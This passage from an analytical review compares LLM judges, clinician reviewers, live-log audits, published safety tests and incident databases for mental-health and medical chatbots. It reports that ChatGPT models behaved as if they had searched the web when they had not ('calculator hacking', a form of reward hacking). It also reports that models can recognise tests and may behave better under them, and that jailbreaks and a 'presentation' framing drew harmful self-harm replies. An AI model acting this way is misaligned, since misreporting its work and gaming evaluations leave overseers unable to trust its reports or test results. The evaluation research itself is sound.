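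The largest gap is in the last row, which covers diagnosing the user with a mental-health condition. Clinicians gave the worst rating 10% of the time on that dimension, and the judge gave it 1.1% of the time. An operator who used this judge to count unauthorised diagnoses would find about a ninth as many as the clinicians did, and could not detect that shortfall from the overall alpha of 0.81.

The clinicians' most frequent complaint was that the chatbot hadn't established whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. This was the reason for more than half of their ratings on confirming risk. Many such conversations would have passed the Ash audit, where the only criterion was whether the user received crisis resources. A chatbot that gives a hotline number but never asks about suicidal thoughts would pass that audit but be rated as having "high potential for harm" in the other study.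 The two failure rates would therefore not be comparable even if both groups of clinicians applied their own criteria perfectly.

### Can a judge replace the clinicians?

The best argument for replacing clinicians with GPT-4o is that adding it to the panel as another rater hardly changed the overall agreement, which went from 0.77 to 0.76. By that measure alone, it rated like another clinician. It was also more consistent than people are likely to be, with an alpha of 0.98 across five gradings of the same conversations.

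A consistent judge can still repeat the same errors. A majority of the clinicians rated 106 replies as having high potential for harm. Of the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges, GPT-5.2 identified 90 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 82, yet Sonnet had the highest overall alpha (0.82, against 0.78 for GPT-5.2). The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but an operator who picked a judge by overall agreement could easily choose the one that missed the largest number of dangerous replies. Individual clinicians would miss some too, and a fair comparison would test each clinician against the other two.

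A judge that works well on one chatbot may also do worse on another. GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. Bias towards its own model might explain part of this, but the other judges showed a similar pattern, and the clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations. Practice ratings had suggested that long replies covering many points are harder to rate consistently. If so, operators need to recheck a judge whenever they change the chatbot.

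Results were similarly mixed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies by Li, Li and colleagues (2026). In studies that compared LLM judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. Judges may favour longer answers, overvalue fluent but weak reasoning and prefer the output of related models. The Parkinson's triage passed fluent wrong answers about drugs, and VERA-MH doesn't test whether a judge can recognise that kind of mistake.

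The evidence supports using a judge for a first rating on questions that the text can settle, such as whether the chatbot gave a crisis number, but not for the final decision about what is critical. In VERA-MH, clinicians wrote the form that served as the judge's instructions, then provided the verdicts that exposed its blind spot about diagnoses. An operator without clinicians could have run the same judge but would not have discovered that blind spot. Bentley and colleagues say that the benchmark shouldn't replace human oversight, and they suggest pooling several judges. Cases on which the pooled judges disagree would be good ones for people to review, together with a sample of those on which they agree.

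### Who employs the reviewers, and how much they can read

All six VERA-MH clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared training and culture may have inflated agreement. The team also computed agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians feedback. This is good practice, but it means the agreement of 0.77 was measured in a closely managed group. It isn't known how well outsiders would agree using only the written form.

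Shared employment can also bias the verdicts. Trials try to prevent this by not assigning reviewers events from their own hospital. Similarly, in the study by Lange and colleagues, only clinicians with no commercial, financial or governance ties to the developer or the foundation decided which events were critical, although the study's independence is still open to dispute. But outside reviewers may not know what the operator told the chatbot to do. An outsider would have needed the study's emergency protocol to recognise two of its three escalation failures.

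Independent double reading also takes a lot of clinicians' time. In the Ash audit, clinicians read each of 344 conversations twice, and the 11 disputed ones a third time. That makes about 700 readings to confirm three failures, or more than 230 per failure. At five minutes a reading, each confirmed failure took about 19 hours of psychologists' time.

The drug-reaction committee saves work by matching the number of readers to the difficulty of the case. If the local investigator is sure that a drug did or didn't cause the event, and a liaison officer agrees, one blinded reviewer checks the decision. Doubtful cases go straight to two blinded reviewers. A chatbot operator might go further and have a second clinician read only the conversations that the first calls critical. In the example of 100 conversations, this would cut the readings from 200 to 105, but the team would never learn of the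 three conversations that only the second reviewer considered critical. Having the second clinician read some of the cleared conversations too would at least show how often this happens.

Workload also limits which conversations clinicians can rate. VERA-MH stopped each conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise rating time, but Morrin points out that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Two clinicians who agree about a short crisis conversation may disagree about a month of gradually stranger ones, where they must also decide when the chatbot should have acted. Rating can be distressing, and the VERA-MH clinicians had access to mental-health support.

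### From transcripts to outcomes

Even when clinicians all agree, they can be wrong about a user, because they are judging only a chat log. Morrin notes that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least, while patients with disorganised, bizarre thoughts may pose no danger. A psychiatrist can see whether a patient in the room is agitated and ask another question, but a clinician reviewing a log cannot.

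VERA-MH assigned each simulated user a level of suicide risk. Clinicians who read the conversations gave the same level in 149 of 208 ratings, and in 53 of the other 59 they rated the risk lower. This may be because a model told to play someone at high risk did not write like one. But a real person at high risk can also write in a way that conceals it, and reviewers would probably underestimate that person's risk too.

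In work published in 2026, Morrin proposed collecting evidence about the people as well as the text. After a short conversation, researchers could ask users how certain they feel of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, then follow their sleep and behaviour. To study serious harm, clinicians would report episodes they suspect a chatbot contributed to and invite the patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link the transcripts to health records showing hospital admissions, use of mental-health legislation, changes of medication and self-harm. They would keep identifying details separate and work in secure systems with strictly limited access.

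This could test whether the clinicians' verdicts are related to harm, which agreement between clinicians can't show. Suppose 1,000 users each donate a conversation and reviewers call 40 critical. If four of those 40 users are admitted to hospital within a month (10%), compared with ten of the other 960 (about 1%), the verdict helps predict admission. If the rates are the same, the reviewers may have agreed on something that doesn't predict admission. The reviewers would have to read the conversations without knowing the outcomes, because almost any transcript looks ominous to someone who knows that the user later attempted suicide.

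A difference in admissions wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused them, because someone who is already very ill may write more alarming messages, get worse replies and go to hospital whatever the chatbot says. Morrin therefore also suggests supervised, low-risk experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as different levels of flattery or different ways of ending a difficult conversation.

Recruitment is also difficult because reports from clinicians cover only people who reached a clinician and whose clinician thought to ask about chatbots. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need transcripts from users who came to no harm. Operators can't easily link transcripts to outcomes afterwards if their logs are as anonymous as those of jAImes. To find out what happened to its users, an operator has to ask for their consent while it can still reach them.

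## How classes from live logs differ from classes from tests and incident reports

Clinicians can judge only the failures they are shown, and in most of the studies so far those failures came from one source, either a log or a test. Stamatis and colleagues used both for the same chatbot, Ash. They audited its live conversations and ran it and six general-purpose models through four published safety tests.

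### Ash on four published tests

Two of the tests no longer separate one model from another, because Ash and the six other models passed both almost every time. Researchers call this saturation. The first test, SimpleSafetyTests, consists of blunt requests for help with something dangerous. The second is a jailbreak test, in which the tester tries over several turns to talk the model out of its safety rules, for instance by calling the request hypothetical or academic. GPT-4 once scored 89% on SimpleSafetyTests, so the saturation partly reflects progress.

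The models did score differently on the other two tests. In one, each model answered each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, and an LLM judge counted the direct answers. The other used 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and the judge counted the harmful replies.

| Model | Direct answers about suicide | Harmful replies, self-harm | Harmful replies, eating disorders | Harmful replies, drugs |
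|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 11.3% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 44.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2% | 29.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19.1% | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 8.2% | 40.1% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 26.7% | 12.7% | 38.1% | 24.5% |

The harmful-reply figures are more useful because a direct answer isn't necessarily bad, such as when a user only wants to know how many Americans die by suicide each year. The three GPT-5 models always gave direct answers to the questions that clinicians had rated least risky, while Ash did so 5% of the time. Ash answered medium-risk questions directly more often (18%), so it seems more likely that it was routinely changing the subject than carefully judging risk. Stamatis and colleagues accept that the test can't distinguish caution from indiscriminate avoidance.

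When the testers added "This is for a presentation" after each prompt in the second test, Ash's rate of harmful replies on self-harm rose from 0.4% to 10%. The jailbreak test had recorded almost no failures from a more elaborate version of the same trick, possibly because it repeats just one suicide scenario and one self-harm scenario. Running two scenarios many times can show that a model is consistent, but it gives little evidence of how the model would handle other scenarios.

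### What the live audit added

The tests ran the Ash model without the safety classifier, the crisis banner or the closer monitoring that follows a confirmed risk. The audit covered the whole product and found 80 risk conversations that the classifier had missed. Tests without the classifier couldn't have revealed those misses. The general-purpose models also ran without the safeguards of the products built on them, so the table doesn't show whether Ash's app is safer than ChatGPT.

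The two methods also counted different failures. In the tests, the judge decides whether the reply to a request or question contains something it shouldn't. The audit counted conversations in which a person at risk received no crisis resources. A judge looking for harmful content would probably have passed the conversation in which Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number.

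In the tests, Ash gave harmful replies to 8.4% of the prompts about eating disorders, and to 18% when the prompts included the added sentence about a presentation. The audit searched only for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so it can't show whether real users get such replies.

The audit's most distinctive contribution was language that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. The user with the private code for self-harm had explained that black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". A later message that mentions only a shape and a colour is meaningless without that explanation, so a test made of single prompts can't include it. A test with several turns could, and it would be easy to write now that the log has supplied the idea.

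### Incident reports and the effect of publicity

Some failures become public because a user posts a screenshot or a journalist writes about them. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 such incidents from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms), social media and news sites. They kept text conversations with credible evidence of what the chatbot had written and some potential harm to the organisation that ran it. The paper gives a total of 136 annotated examples, while their online summary gives 134. Half are corrected versions of the other half, so the taxonomy is based on about 68 real conversations.

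The team sorted the cases into ten hazard categories. The largest is misinformation and fabrication, with about a third of the cases. The next largest are replies that don't fit the conversation (12%), disruption by users who manipulate the system (10%) and conduct that damages the brand (9%). Failure to protect a vulnerable person accounts for 5%. These proportions reflect the decision to classify harm from the operator's perspective, and 87% of that harm was damage to reputation. A chatbot that insults its own company gets a separate class, while a wrong answer about a tablet is in the same class as Meta's BlenderBot calling a Dutch politician a terrorist.

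Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether existing filters would have caught the failures. OpenAI's moderation service flagged eight of the 68 unsafe conversations and none of the 68 corrected ones. LLM Guard, which combines several detectors, flagged 52 unsafe conversations but also 35 corrected ones. (The paper gives its false-positive rate as 40%, but that is the share of its flags that were wrong. It flagged 51% of the corrected conversations.) GPT-4o did best, flagging 61 unsafe conversations and five corrected ones, but it had an advantage because its instructions listed the categories that the researchers had derived from the same incidents.

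The failures that filters miss are still informative. For example, Air Canada's chatbot described a discount that the airline didn't offer. A filter for hateful or violent language can't detect that kind of error without knowing the airline's prices.

A larger study found quite different classes to be the most common. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 public incidents from the same database and a second one by 41 harms and 14 causes. The most common cause was malicious use (198 incidents), followed by problematic collection or use of data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) and hallucination (56). Malicious use ranks so high partly because the study included images, audio and video, and many of the incidents were deepfakes. Only 219 of the 499 incidents involved text.

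Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic video. A reviewer reading the log of the tool that made the video would see a satisfied user and could miss the harm to the subject.

Publicity distorts the proportions in both collections. Suppose chatbots give 1,000 dangerous answers about medicines and swear at ten customers. If one in 1,000 of the drug errors and half of the outbursts become public, an incident database will contain one drug error and five outbursts. Somebody has to recognise a drug error before it can become public, as with voluntary reports of side effects, whereas anyone can see the problem in a screenshot of a swearing chatbot. Reiter adds that the law requires reports of harm from medicines but not of chatbot incidents, and that most people have never heard of the databases.

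Gradual harms are especially scarce in the incident reports, because both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event. Of the 499 incidents, one is coded as addiction and one as over-reliance. From live traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment.

Public reports may also lack the details needed to judge harm. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down. Nobody could establish whether the dog had been beyond help, so the coders assumed the worst case. The rule is reasonable if coders apply it consistently, but it means some of the study's "harms" are only potential, as they are in most logs.

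### Mapping the classes

The table below matches the main classes from the three sources. The test classes come from Chandra and colleagues and the incident classes from Le Jeune and colleagues, unless the cell names another source. In one row, "calculator hacking" refers to ChatGPT using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

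| Failure | Tests | Live logs | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false information | Specialised advice, in AILuminate (partial match) | Knowledge boundary failure, in Lange and colleagues; confidence trap, in Potts and Sudhof | Misinformation and fabrication |
| Poor response to a crisis | Crisis escalation failure | Escalation failure, in Lange and colleagues | Vulnerable individual misguidance |
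| Manipulation by the user | Jailbreaks, in Stamatis and colleagues | Robustness failure, in Lange and colleagues | Operational disruption |
| Unhealthy attachment | Boundary erosion | Emotional reliance, in OpenAI's guides | Over-reliance and addiction, in Li and colleagues |
| Reply that misses the user's goal | Goal misalignment, in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* | Silent mismatch and drift, in Potts and Sudhof | Interaction disconnect |
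| Harmful beliefs confirmed over many turns | Validation spiral | Sycophancy and delusional content, in Moore and colleagues | None |
| Warmth that fades into routine | Empathy fatigue | None | None |
| User who gives up silently | None | Walkaway, in Potts and Sudhof | None |
| Pretended web search | None | Calculator hacking, in Williams and colleagues | None |
| Embarrassment to the operator | None | None | Brand-damaging conduct |
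| Training data taken without consent | None | None | Problematic data collection and use, in Li and colleagues |

The matches are approximate. For example, Chandra and colleagues' class for harmful guidance includes any specific medical advice, so it overlaps with the first row only when the advice is wrong. A failure can also occur in a setting where no class covers it. Chatbots presumably become mechanical in live use too, but none of the teams reading logs made a class for it.

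The first five rows have a match in every column, and they include the failures most likely to injure a patient. The three sources therefore overlap on the broad dangers more than their different names suggest. They differ on failures that only one kind of evidence reveals. A simulated patient doesn't close the app in frustration, so the walkaway has no equivalent in tests. A log doesn't record where the developer got its training data. A journalist can find out that a company withdrew its chatbot, but seldom gets the months of messages that would show a delusion growing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, similarly describes the interaction as among the least consistently recorded parts of an incident report.

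Most benchmarks, such as AILuminate, sort failures by forbidden content or type of attack, because a grader can check a single reply against a rule. Tests with longer conversations fit this description less well. In the tests by Mock and colleagues, simulated teenagers caused failures just by pushing back, without attempting a jailbreak. Classes from tests and logs are becoming more alike as tests come to resemble conversations. Classes from incident reports will probably remain different from both, because how newsworthy a failure is has little to do with how often it happens.

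### Whether logs reveal what tests can't

Lange and colleagues argue that the most important failures become visible when real users write unprompted. Six months of informal testing had revealed none of the failures in the Parkinson's chatbot, although they concede that systematic testing might have caught some.

A rough calculation supports that concession. The neurologists found critical errors in 4% of the conversations that the triage had rated good. If testers had asked 75 similar questions before launch and a neurologist had checked every answer with the same care, they would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one such error ($1-0.96^{75}\approx 0.95$). Nobody knows how often the crisis protocol failed, but if it failed for one explicit message in five, 14 test messages would have had about the same chance of exposing a failure. The team did not document the informal testing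 as a formal study, so outsiders can't tell whether it used too few questions, used questions that were too easy, or missed the errors by chance.

The calculation assumes that the testers' questions would have resembled the users' questions. Logs have an advantage here because they contain what users actually asked, whereas writers of test questions tend to include what a doctor would want to know. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2026) found that people who consulted chatbots about medical problems often didn't know what information to give the model. The replies often mixed good and bad advice, and people struggled to tell them apart. But the researchers observed these problems in a study, not in logs, so testers can also discover them before launch if they recruit ordinary people instead of writing the questions themselves.

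Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell conventional tests from real ChatGPT conversations. It classified at least 98.9% of the test material as a test, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test when asked doesn't mean that a model changes its behaviour because of it. But if a model does behave better in tests, testers could miss a whole class of failure, and reading the logs would be the natural way to find it.

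Calculator hacking is the best example of a class that came from deployment. It appeared in live traffic with GPT-5.1, and the developers had not been tracking it. It is a new form of reward hacking, a known fault in which a model earns credit without doing the intended work, so it counts as a new class only if the existing classes are narrower than reward hacking. The same is true of the Parkinson's drug errors, which were new to the operator but familiar to anyone who had read about hallucination.

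Tests can also add classes that a live service has missed. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* started with five classes from known production problems, including hallucination and lost context, and added five more after ten runs with simulated users. One of the new classes is the simulated user stepping out of character. The rest are faults in the agent, such as pursuing the wrong goal or giving a generic reply. The original five probably came from problems that staff already knew about, so a careful reading of the logs might have revealed the same faults.

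Real and test data sometimes lead to much the same classes. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used real patient records from British general practice, not chat logs, and grouped 178 failures in 148 patients under five reasons. Failures to reason about the patient's context outnumbered factual errors six to one. The paper cites an earlier study of 11 models on seven medical benchmarks, which also traced most of the remaining errors to reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

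The evidence suggests that logs contain situations testers haven't thought of, and that reading them is a good way to find missing tests. None of the examples shows a class of failure that tests couldn't reproduce once someone had described it. Months-long delusional spirals come closest, because a convincing simulation would need a user whose beliefs, sleep and relationships change over that time.

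### The comparison nobody has made

A fair comparison would take one version of one chatbot, build one taxonomy from tests and another from its logs, and set the rules for both in advance. No published study seems to have done this. The Ash study used one system, but its tests and its audit covered different configurations and failures.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI started with a fixed list of 20 categories of misbehaviour and compared two ways of predicting how often each would occur in live use. One was OpenAI's replay method, applied to a random sample of old conversations. The other was a set of "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, which covered only categories of forbidden content, such as hate and harassment. Over three releases, the live rate of a category covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The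 replay method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

A hard test can miss a change that appears in live traffic. For extremist content, no model failed any of the Challenging Prompts, but the failure rate in live traffic rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

For GPT-5.4, the replay's predictions were no better overall than assuming that each category would stay at the previous model's rate. The replay also predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product.

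This study can't show whether logs and tests produce different classes, because the researchers applied the same labels to both. They searched the live GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. With about 700,000 conversations, they expected to detect any new kind that occurred in at least 0.003% of them, assuming their search would catch anything that appeared ten times. They could have missed a kind that was rarer or that their search couldn't detect.

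To compare the taxonomies themselves, an operator could have one team test a chatbot without seeing its logs and another team read the logs without seeing the test results. Clinicians who didn't know whether each failure came from a test or a log would confirm the serious ones, and a third team would match the two sets of classes. The testers would then try to reproduce every class found only in the logs. If they could reproduce a class in ten new conversations, testing could have found it, but if they still couldn't after thousands, that would be the first good evidence that logs reveal failures that tests can't.

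### Tests built from logged failures

Operators can combine the two methods without waiting for such a study by turning each confirmed failure into a test and running it whenever they change the system. The re-test of the Parkinson's conversation about suicide used only one conversation. A larger test set would cover all nine confirmed failures, with rewordings and harmless look-alikes of each.

The Challenging Prompts are a test set of this kind, and their poor record shows that such sets are useful for checking whether an old failure has returned, but not for estimating how often the new version will fail. Other hard tests have the same limit. Estimating that rate requires a random sample of conversations, like the one in the replay.

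Sharing these tests is harder than building them. Lange and colleagues published their triage instructions and rubric but keep their logs private, because they can't fully remove identifying details from users' words without losing clinical meaning. Stamatis and colleagues also withhold their transcripts, although the four published tests they used are public. Le Jeune and colleagues could release whole conversations because those were already public, but using public conversations reintroduces the bias towards failures that attract attention.

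Rewriting a conversation loses more for some failures than for others. A question about whether amantadine helps with tremor reveals little about the person who asked it, so an operator could publish it almost unchanged. For the private code, a test writer could invent different symbols and keep the structure of an early explanation followed by a later coded message. A message about suicide after a diagnosis is harder to rewrite because the family details that identify the writer may also be what a clinician needs to judge how serious the danger is. The rewritten version may also state the danger more plainly than the original did. A clinician should therefore judge the new version instead of relying on the verdict for the original.

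Users can also agree to publication, as WildChat's did. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with newer models to test whether outsiders could predict live failure rates without private logs. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better in a category, compared with 50% for guessing. Such predictions are useful for roughly ranking common failures, but the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when few people used chatbots as they do now.

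Outside researchers might get better results if they sent an operator the definition of a failure class and the operator applied it to its own logs, returning only the counts. This would keep the conversations private, but the researchers would have to trust the operator's labelling and couldn't read the conversations to look for new classes. Operators may refuse even this because, as Reiter points out, companies treat usage data as commercially sensitive. He suggests that governments could require them to report safety problems, as many already do for medicines.
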